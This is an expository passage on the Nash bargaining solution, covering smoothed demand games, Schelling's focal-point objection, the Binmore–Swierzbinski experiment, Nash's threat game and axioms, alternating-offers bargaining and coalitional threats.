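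A defender of Nash can reply that Carlsson changed the payoff rule as well as the noise. If the unclaimed surplus is lost, as in the demand game, or divided equally, the errors lead to the ordinary Nash bargaining solution. This is a good defence of the result for Nash's own game. The result is harder to apply to a real negotiation, because bargainers rarely destroy what they leave unclaimed, and anyone applying it has to specify who would get that surplus.

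Players might also make mistakes in choosing a demand. *The Nash Demand Game Revisited* (2000) lets them choose any demand, but makes demands with higher expected utility more likely. Players lean toward modest claims because asking for too much lowers their payoff more than asking for too little. In computed examples, their demands approach the Nash bargaining solution as both players' error parameters go to zero at the same rate. This supports Nash's selection, although the evidence is numerical and assuming the same rate is another way of treating the players equally.

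Other models select different solutions. *Positive feedback in coordination games* (2017) studies two populations whose members play the demand game and sometimes depart from the established split. Under one rule for these departures, called intentional logit choice, the split that emerges in the long run is a new solution rather than Nash's. *Stability, Fairness and Random Walks in the Bargaining Problem* (2017) randomly varies the disagreement point instead of the frontier. A player gains from this variation if their average payoff at nearby disagreement points is higher than their payoff at the current one. Under the Nash bargaining solution, one player or the other can gain in this way, and the only nontrivial solution that removes the incentive is a different one. The best defence of Nash's argument is that the players in his model know the disagreement point when they make their demands.

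Noise can also favour one side. Wolitzky (2022), in *Unobserved-Offers Bargaining*, considers players who see each other's claims imperfectly. When both make claims, a player does better if the other side sees her claim more precisely. Together, these models support the Nash bargaining solution for some kinds of noise, but not for noise in general.

### Schelling on symmetry and expectations

The economist Thomas Schelling made a deeper objection in *For the Abandonment of Symmetry in the Theory of Cooperative Games*, a RAND paper of May 1958. He questioned whether rational bargainers must expect a symmetric result at all. He reprinted the argument as an appendix to a well-known book two years later.

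He began with the end of a negotiation. Suppose Ann and Ben may talk until midnight, when a referee checks whether their latest offers are compatible. Because changing an offer takes some time, however little, there is a last moment when each can still do so, and neither can see the other's final choice soon enough to respond. Open bargaining therefore ends in a demand game, and either player can bring this about by refusing to agree earlier. If the rules are the same for both, Ann and Ben might as well skip the earlier bargaining.

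This makes the demand game look more realistic, but Schelling thought that symmetric rules left out most of what matters in bargaining. He imagined a turnstile that lets a player leave the room but not return. If Ann demands most of the money and leaves first, she can't return to change her demand, so Ben must accept what remains or get nothing.

The second part of the argument is about expectations. Schelling (1960), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, imagines two players who readily agree to divide $100 into $80 and $20. The second player expects the first to demand $80, the first expects the second to accept $20, and each knows what the other expects. Perhaps they have read that two earlier players divided the money this way. Their expectations are consistent and correct, so Schelling can find no error in their reasoning. We can call them irrational only if we already define rationality to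 include symmetry.

In Schelling's view, the players have a coordination problem and need a clue that leads them both to the same split. The clue could be symmetry, a precedent or a notice on a blackboard. A split that stands out in this way is now called a focal point. Schelling regarded smoothing as another such clue. It was "in no sense logically necessary", he wrote, but it could still guide players who had nothing better.

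Schelling extended this to the Nash bargaining solution. Suppose two partners see the frontier of a bargaining problem and win a prize if, without talking, they pick coordinates that form any point on it. He guessed that people familiar with Nash's theory would choose Nash's point, because they needed some unique point and this one was available. Nash's point might attract people in bargaining for the same reason.

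The strongest answer is that smoothing can do more than provide a clue. Take the pie of size 1 with the exponential h, and suppose that both players expect 0.80 for Ann and 0.20 for Ben. At ε = 0.01, Ben's best reply to a demand of 0.80 is 0.222. Demanding this instead of 0.20 raises his expected payoff by about $1.15 on a $100 pie. If Ann comes to expect 0.222, her best reply is 0.784, to which Ben's is 0.237. Expecting 80–20 therefore gives the players reason to depart from it, even though they shared the expectation at the start. Schelling's two players made no mistake in a game with a sharp frontier, but one of them would be making a mistake in the smoothed game.

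This reply is weaker when the blur is narrower, because players then lose less by following a precedent. At ε = 0.0001, Ben gains only about 1 cent by departing from 80–20, so the expectation of that split might survive because nobody bothers to collect the cent. Experiments would be needed to show whether people do bother.

### An experiment with a blurred frontier

Binmore, Swierzbinski and colleagues (1993), in *Focal Points and Bargaining*, tested this at the University of Michigan. They had 252 students play a smoothed demand game on networked computers, in groups of 12. Each student played 10 practice games against simulated opponents and then 40 real games against others in their group, changing partners and roles often. The students earned lottery tickets, each worth a 1% chance of $10. Paying in chances of a fixed prize was meant to remove differences in attitudes to risk.

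In the feasible set, player I could get up to 10 tickets in a game and player II up to 5. Demands just outside the set could still succeed, with a probability that fell smoothly to zero at 10% beyond the frontier. During practice, the simulated opponents steered each group toward one of four splits: equal gains; the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives both players the same fraction of the most each could get; the Nash bargaining solution; and the utilitarian solution, which maximizes the total.

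The experimenters then measured how far the groups' typical demands were from the split they had practised:

| Practised split | Tickets for players I and II | Distance at the start of real play | Distance at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal gains | (4.1, 4.1) | 0.71 | 2.64 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | (6.8, 3.4) | 0.30 | 0.84 |
| Nash | (8.4, 2.9) | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Utilitarian | (9.9, 2.1) | 0.98 | 1.55 |

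The groups moved away from equal gains and the utilitarian split, while those that had practised the Nash bargaining solution stayed near it. The experimenters had expected all four splits to persist because the gains from leaving them were so small, but the typical player pursued gains of a fraction of a cent. Even a weak incentive can therefore overturn an established expectation, which supports treating smoothing as more than a clue.

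The results are less clear about which equilibrium people reach. With continuous demands, the game would have had one equilibrium with a chance of agreement, close to the Nash bargaining solution. But the students could change their demands only in steps of 0.1 tickets, which created 12 such equilibria, from (6.3, 3.6) to (9.3, 2.5). The five groups that started from equal gains ended with median demands for player I between 6.35 and 7.2, in the lower part of this range and well short of 8.4. The three groups that started at the Nash bargaining solution ended between 8.0 and 8.55. The groups moved away from splits that were not equilibria, but their starting points still influenced where they ended, much as Schelling would have expected.

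The display may also have encouraged this behaviour. It showed the other players' latest demands and, in most groups, the expected payoff from any demand the student was considering. Binmore and colleagues acknowledge that this drew attention to small improvements. Five more groups started from equal gains without the payoff indicator and moved just as far from them, though they could still see the other players' demands.

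After the last game, the experimenters asked the students what split would be fair. The typical answer in each group was close to what that group had ended up demanding, so the students' idea of fairness seems to have followed from how they played. Only 89 of the 252 said that people ought to "play fair" in such a situation; the others thought it acceptable to use whatever bargaining power one has.

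## The threat stage, the axioms and the Nash program

Nash wanted the demand game to have a single result so that he could work out which threats rational players would make. The threats come before the demands and fix the disagreement point. If the same pair of threats could lead to many splits, neither player could tell what a threat was worth. The smoothing argument selects one split, the Nash bargaining solution, for each disagreement point, so the choice of threats becomes a game with known payoffs.

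### A game of pure conflict

Suppose Ann chooses between top and bottom, and Ben between left and right. Their payoffs, with Ann's first, are:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 6, 4 | 2, 3 |
| Bottom | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |

Suppose also that utility is transferable, so either player can give some to the other, one for one. The players reach the highest total, 10, by playing top and left, and they can agree to divide it in any way.

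If carrying out the threats would give (q₁, q₂), the Nash product is largest when both players gain equally over that pair. Ann therefore receives q₁ plus half of what the agreement adds:

q₁ + (10 − q₁ − q₂)/2 = (10 + q₁ − q₂)/2.

Ben receives (10 − q₁ + q₂)/2. Only the difference q₁ − q₂ matters. Ann wants it to be large and Ben wants it small, so their interests in choosing threats are exactly opposed.

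| Threats | Result if carried out | q₁ − q₂ | Agreed split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top, left | (6, 4) | 2 | 6, 4 |
| Top, right | (2, 3) | −1 | 4.5, 5.5 |
| Bottom, left | (1, 0) | 1 | 5.5, 4.5 |
| Bottom, right | (0, 0) | 0 | 5, 5 |

Ben does better by threatening right, whatever Ann threatens. Ann does better by threatening bottom if Ben threatens right. So they threaten bottom and right, and then agree to play top and left, with Ann giving Ben 1. Neither carries out a threat, and each ends up with 5.

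With no threats or agreements, Ann would choose top whatever Ben did, Ben would choose left, and they would get (6, 4). These payoffs already add up to 10, so the threats only move 1 from Ann to Ben. Ben gains because playing right hurts Ann more than it hurts him. When she plays top, it lowers his payoff by 1 and hers by 4. Ann limits her loss by threatening to play bottom, which also hurts her opponent more. When Ben plays right, it lowers her payoff by 2 and his by 3.

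Ann guarantees herself at least 5 by threatening bottom, and Ben does the same by threatening right. If utility is transferable and players may threaten to choose by lottery, von Neumann's theorem on zero-sum games guarantees that such a pair of threats exists. Even without transferable utility, the players' interests are directly opposed, because every agreed split lies on the efficient frontier, where anything that helps Ann must hurt Ben. Binmore and colleagues state Nash's general result that the threat game has an equilibrium and that all its equilibria lead to the same agreement.

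The result depends on the smoothing argument. In the original demand game, Ann's share could be anything from 2 to 7 after threats of top and right, and anything from 0 to 10 after bottom and right, so she would have no way to choose between top and bottom.

### Why the threats must bind

Suppose the talks fail after Ann and Ben have threatened bottom and right. Carrying out the threats would leave them both with nothing. If Ann could change her mind, she would play top, and Ben, expecting this, would play left, so they would be back at (6, 4). If both players can foresee this, the threats are only bluffs and Ben can't get his extra unit.

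At the Nobel seminar recorded by Kuhn and colleagues, the game theorist John Harsanyi included both enforceable agreements and irrevocable threats in the definition of a cooperative game. Threats are harder to enforce than agreements. A court will hold Ann to a contract if Ben asks it to, but once the talks have failed, neither of them wants her to be held to her threat to play bottom.

Abreu and Pearce (2015), in *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, argue that enforcement is "much less problematic" when the two players meet repeatedly and can sign contracts. Abreu and Pearce (2007), in *Bargaining, Reputation, and Equilibrium Selection in Repeated Games with Contracts*, show one way this can work. The players play the game in every round while they bargain. Either can accept the other's current offer at any time, and the resulting contract governs all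 later play. There is a small chance that a player is stubborn and will follow an announced plan regardless of the consequences.

A threat is now what a player does while waiting for an agreement. Ann may play bottom even though top would give her a higher payoff that round, because switching would reveal that she isn't stubborn. Her concern for her reputation makes her carry out the threat, so the outside enforcer is no longer needed.

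Suppose Ann holds out for 5 a round and Ben for 6, while they play bottom and right. If Ann gives in she gets 4 a round, and if Ben gives in he gets 5. Each would get 1 more a round if the other gave in first, but Ann loses 4 and Ben loses 5 for each round they wait. Ben, who asked for more, has the stronger reason to give in. Abreu and Pearce prove that as the chance of real stubbornness goes to zero, a player can secure almost exactly the share from Nash's threat model by insisting on it and playing Nash's threat in the meantime. The players still need a court to enforce their contracts, but not to enforce their threats.

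### The derivation from axioms

In 1950 Nash had derived his solution from four conditions, without describing any negotiation:

- Efficiency: the players don't settle on one feasible pair if another would make both better off.
- Symmetry: if exchanging the players leaves the feasible set unchanged, both get the same utility. Nash took this to express equal bargaining skill.
- Independence of utility scales: if we measure Ann's utility in different units, her result changes by the same conversion and the actual deal stays the same.
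- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: if some feasible pairs disappear but the solution is still available, it remains the solution.

Nash proved that only the Nash bargaining solution meets all four axioms. We can set the disagreement point at (0, 0) and rescale both utilities so that the feasible pair with the largest product becomes (1, 1). No feasible pair can then total more than 2. If one did, a small step from (1, 1) towards it would raise the product above 1, and the new pair would still be feasible because the feasible set is convex.

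The feasible set therefore fits inside a large square that has one side on the line u₁ + u₂ = 2 and is symmetric between the players. If the whole square were feasible, efficiency and symmetry would require (1, 1). Cutting the square back to the actual feasible set removes other alternatives but keeps (1, 1), so (1, 1) is still the solution. Undoing the rescaling gives the pair with the largest product in the original units.

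In the example of the dollar divided between a risk-neutral Ann and a risk-averse Ben, the solution gives Ann two thirds. The rescaling multiplies Ann's utilities by 1.5 and Ben's by about 1.73. At the solution, the rescaled utilities total 2, compared with 1.97 at the even split and 1.90 if Ann gets 90 cents.

Independence of irrelevant alternatives is the condition most open to dispute. Suppose Ann and Ben are dividing $100, both valuing money in proportion to its amount, and a new rule stops Ben from taking more than $70. The even split is still available, so under Nash's condition it remains the solution. But the most Ben could get has fallen, which arguably weakens his position. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which depends on the most each player could get, would now give Ann about $59 and Ben $41. Nash defended the condition by arguing that if the players would have agreed on $50 each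 anyway, they should be willing to promise in advance not to pursue the deals that the rule forbids.

The 1953 paper adds two axioms to cover threats. The first is that removing some of a player's threats can't make that player better off. In the example, Ben's share falls from 5 to 4 if he can no longer threaten right. The second is that we can limit each player to a single threat without making a given player better off. Limiting Ann to bottom and Ben to right still leaves Ann with 5. Together, the two axioms reduce a game with many threats to one with a fixed disagreement point, which the earlier axioms settle.

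### How the two derivations support each other

In a 1953 passage that Binmore and colleagues quote, Nash called the two approaches complementary because "each helps to justify and clarify the other". For example, in the smoothed game, a player at the even split decides whether to ask for a few more cents, and the $70 limit on Ben's share does not affect that choice. The demand game therefore gives a reason to accept the independence axiom, at least in bargaining of this kind. Serrano, in a 2021 survey of the field, recalls that Nash called the kind of influence missing here "action at a distance".

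The axioms do not refer to simultaneous demands, so they in turn give some reason to expect the same split under other procedures. They do less to justify symmetry, because both derivations assume it.

Nash had described the general method two years earlier, on the last page of text in *Non-Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1951). He proposed to study a cooperative game by modelling the negotiation that comes before it. Each step of the negotiation becomes a move in a larger game, in which the players choose independently. If the larger game has a definite value for each player, that value is also the player's value for the cooperative game. The task is to find "a suitable, and convincing, non-cooperative model for the negotiation". Nash reported that he had already obtained values for all finite two-person cooperative games in this way, and cited the paper that would appear in 1953.

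Harsanyi said at the Nobel seminar that game theorists have this passage in mind when they speak of Nash's program. He recalled that Nash's papers at first led researchers to treat cooperative and noncooperative theory as almost separate subjects, and that the program became influential only in the 1970s. Binmore and colleagues give the program a broader aim than Nash did. They want to classify the institutions under which people negotiate and find a suitable solution for each class, using explicit games as the test.

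### Alternating offers

The best-known model in the program after Nash's own replaces simultaneous demands with alternating offers. Ann proposes a division of a pie of size 1, and Ben accepts or refuses. If he refuses, there is a small probability p that the talks break down and both get nothing. Otherwise Ben makes the next proposal, and they keep alternating with no limit on the number of rounds.

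Nash equilibrium alone doesn't settle this game either. Let p be 0.1, and suppose Ben plans always to hold out for 0.9. Ann's best reply may be to offer him 0.9. But if she offered 0.85 instead, refusing would bring Ben at most 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so he should accept. Subgame-perfect equilibrium, another of Selten's concepts, excludes such plans by requiring each player's plan to be a best reply at every point the talks could reach, even those the players don't expect to reach.

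Let x be the proposer's share. By refusing, the other player can become the next proposer with probability 1 − p, which is worth (1 − p)x. The proposer offers exactly that much and keeps the rest, so

x = 1 − (1 − p)x, which gives x = 1/(2 − p).

No other division is possible. Let M be the most that a proposer gets in any subgame-perfect equilibrium, and m the least. The other player can get at least (1 − p)m by refusing, so M is at most 1 − (1 − p)m. The other player can get at most (1 − p)M by refusing, so m is at least 1 − (1 − p)M. Subtracting the second bound from the first shows that M − m is at most (1 − p)(M − m), so M and m must be equal.

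The proposer has a small advantage, which disappears as p shrinks. The table also covers the earlier case of a risk-averse Ben.

| p | Ann's share if she proposes | Ann's share if Ben proposes | Same, Ben risk-averse: Ann proposes | Same, Ben risk-averse: Ben proposes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.526 | 0.474 | 0.701 | 0.631 |
| 0.01 | 0.503 | 0.497 | 0.670 | 0.663 |

In both cases Ann's share approaches the Nash bargaining solution, one half or two thirds. To see why, let (u₁, u₂) be the utilities when Ann proposes and (v₁, v₂) the utilities when Ben does. Each player, when responding, gets 1 − p times what he or she would get as proposer:

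v₁ = (1 − p)u₁ and u₂ = (1 − p)v₂.

Then u₁u₂ = (1 − p)u₁v₂ = v₁v₂, so the two proposals have the same Nash product. Along the frontier this product rises to a single peak and then falls, so the peak lies between the two proposals. As p goes to zero, both proposals converge to the peak.

Refusing an offer is much like asking for an extra cent in the smoothed game, because a player risks the whole deal for a slightly larger share, and the risk is the same for both players. The two models differ on commitment. A player's one demand is final in the demand game, whereas only an accepted offer binds in the alternating-offers game, so Ann can offer 0.6 straight after calling 0.5 her last word. Because the models reach the same split from such different assumptions, together they support it better than either does alone.

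Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, compared this model with one in which the players face no risk of breakdown but dislike waiting. The outcome again approaches a Nash bargaining solution as the loss from delay becomes negligible, though patience now affects the shares. If Ben discounts the future at twice Ann's rate, her share of the pie tends to two thirds. The result also needs a finely divisible pie. If a dollar can be split only into whole cents, and waiting a round reduces its value to the players by less than 1%, every division is an equilibrium outcome again.

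### Threats that count in full and threats that only set a floor

Explicit models can also help economists decide where to put the disagreement point, a choice the axioms leave open. Suppose Ben could walk away from the pie and get 0.3 elsewhere, while Ann would get nothing. If the disagreement point is (0, 0.3), the Nash bargaining solution gives Ben 0.65. This disagreement point is right for Nash's threat model, where Ben can commit to leaving.

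With alternating offers, Ben can't use an outside offer of 0.3 to raise his share. If the loss from delay is negligible, he expects about 0.5 by staying, so he would be foolish to leave for 0.3 and Ann can ignore the possibility. He gets 0.5, as if he had no alternative. Only an outside offer above 0.5, such as 0.6, helps him, and then he gets just the value of that offer. According to Ray and Vohra's *Nash Bargaining with Coalitional Threats* (2024), Ken Binmore, Avner Shaked and John Sutton found experimental support for this pattern in 1989.

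Ray and Vohra study bargaining among several people, where a smaller group may threaten to leave and make its own deal. They derive a solution from axioms close to Nash's, plus a new one about what is chosen when payoffs grow and the threats stay the same. The solution maximizes the product of everyone's gains over the disagreement point, among the divisions that no group would reject. A group rejects a division if its threat would make every member better off. Unlike the disagreement payoffs, the groups' threats are never subtracted from anyone's payoff, and they affect the solution only by ruling out divisions.

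Suppose Ann, Ben and a third player, Cara, can share 12 if they all agree, and get nothing if no group forms. The solution is 4 each. If Ann and Ben could leave together and take 3 each, nothing would change. If they could take 5 each, they would reject 4, and a solution would give one of them 5 and the other two players 3.5 each. Giving Ann 5 is enough to keep the group together, because she no longer gains by leaving. Giving Ben 5 works equally well, so there are two solutions.

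### What a supporting game can show

A noncooperative game that leads to a solution shows that rational players could reach it under the game's rules. Such results are useful but fairly easy to obtain. By Serrano's rough count, researchers added 69 papers to the program between 2006 and 2020, supporting many different solutions. In one model he describes, the players reach the Nash bargaining solution if they can't revise their claims and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution if they always can. A game therefore counts in favour of a solution only to the extent that its rules resemble the negotiation in question.

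Small changes in how commitment works can matter as much as whether players can commit at all. Dutta (2023), in *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment*, repeats the demand game until the players agree, and lets a player whose demand clashes with the other's back down for a penalty that rises with the amount conceded. In equilibria that the players would never want to renegotiate, the split tends to the Kalai solution as the penalties are made ever larger. This solution gives the players utility gains in a fixed proportion, which depends on their patience and their penalties for backing down. If the proportion is one to one, a risk-neutral Ann bargaining with the risk-averse Ben gets about 62 cents of the dollar, compared with 67 under Nash's solution.

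With more than two players, noncooperative models can fail to predict a single division. Binmore and colleagues describe an example by Shaked in which three players take turns to propose a division and all must agree. Unless the players are very impatient, any division can be a subgame-perfect equilibrium outcome. Researchers often get a single prediction by assuming that players ignore the history of the talks, but that assumption also needs to be justified.

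The solution for Ann, Ben and Cara likewise depends on what a breakaway pair could do. Olivier Compte and Philippe Jehiel, whose 2010 model Serrano also covers, select the division with the largest product among those that no group can improve on by any split of its own. If Ann and Ben can divide their 10 however they like, they must receive at least 10 between them, so they get 5 each and Cara gets 2. In Ray and Vohra's version she gets 3.5, because the pair can threaten only the even split that its own bargaining would produce.
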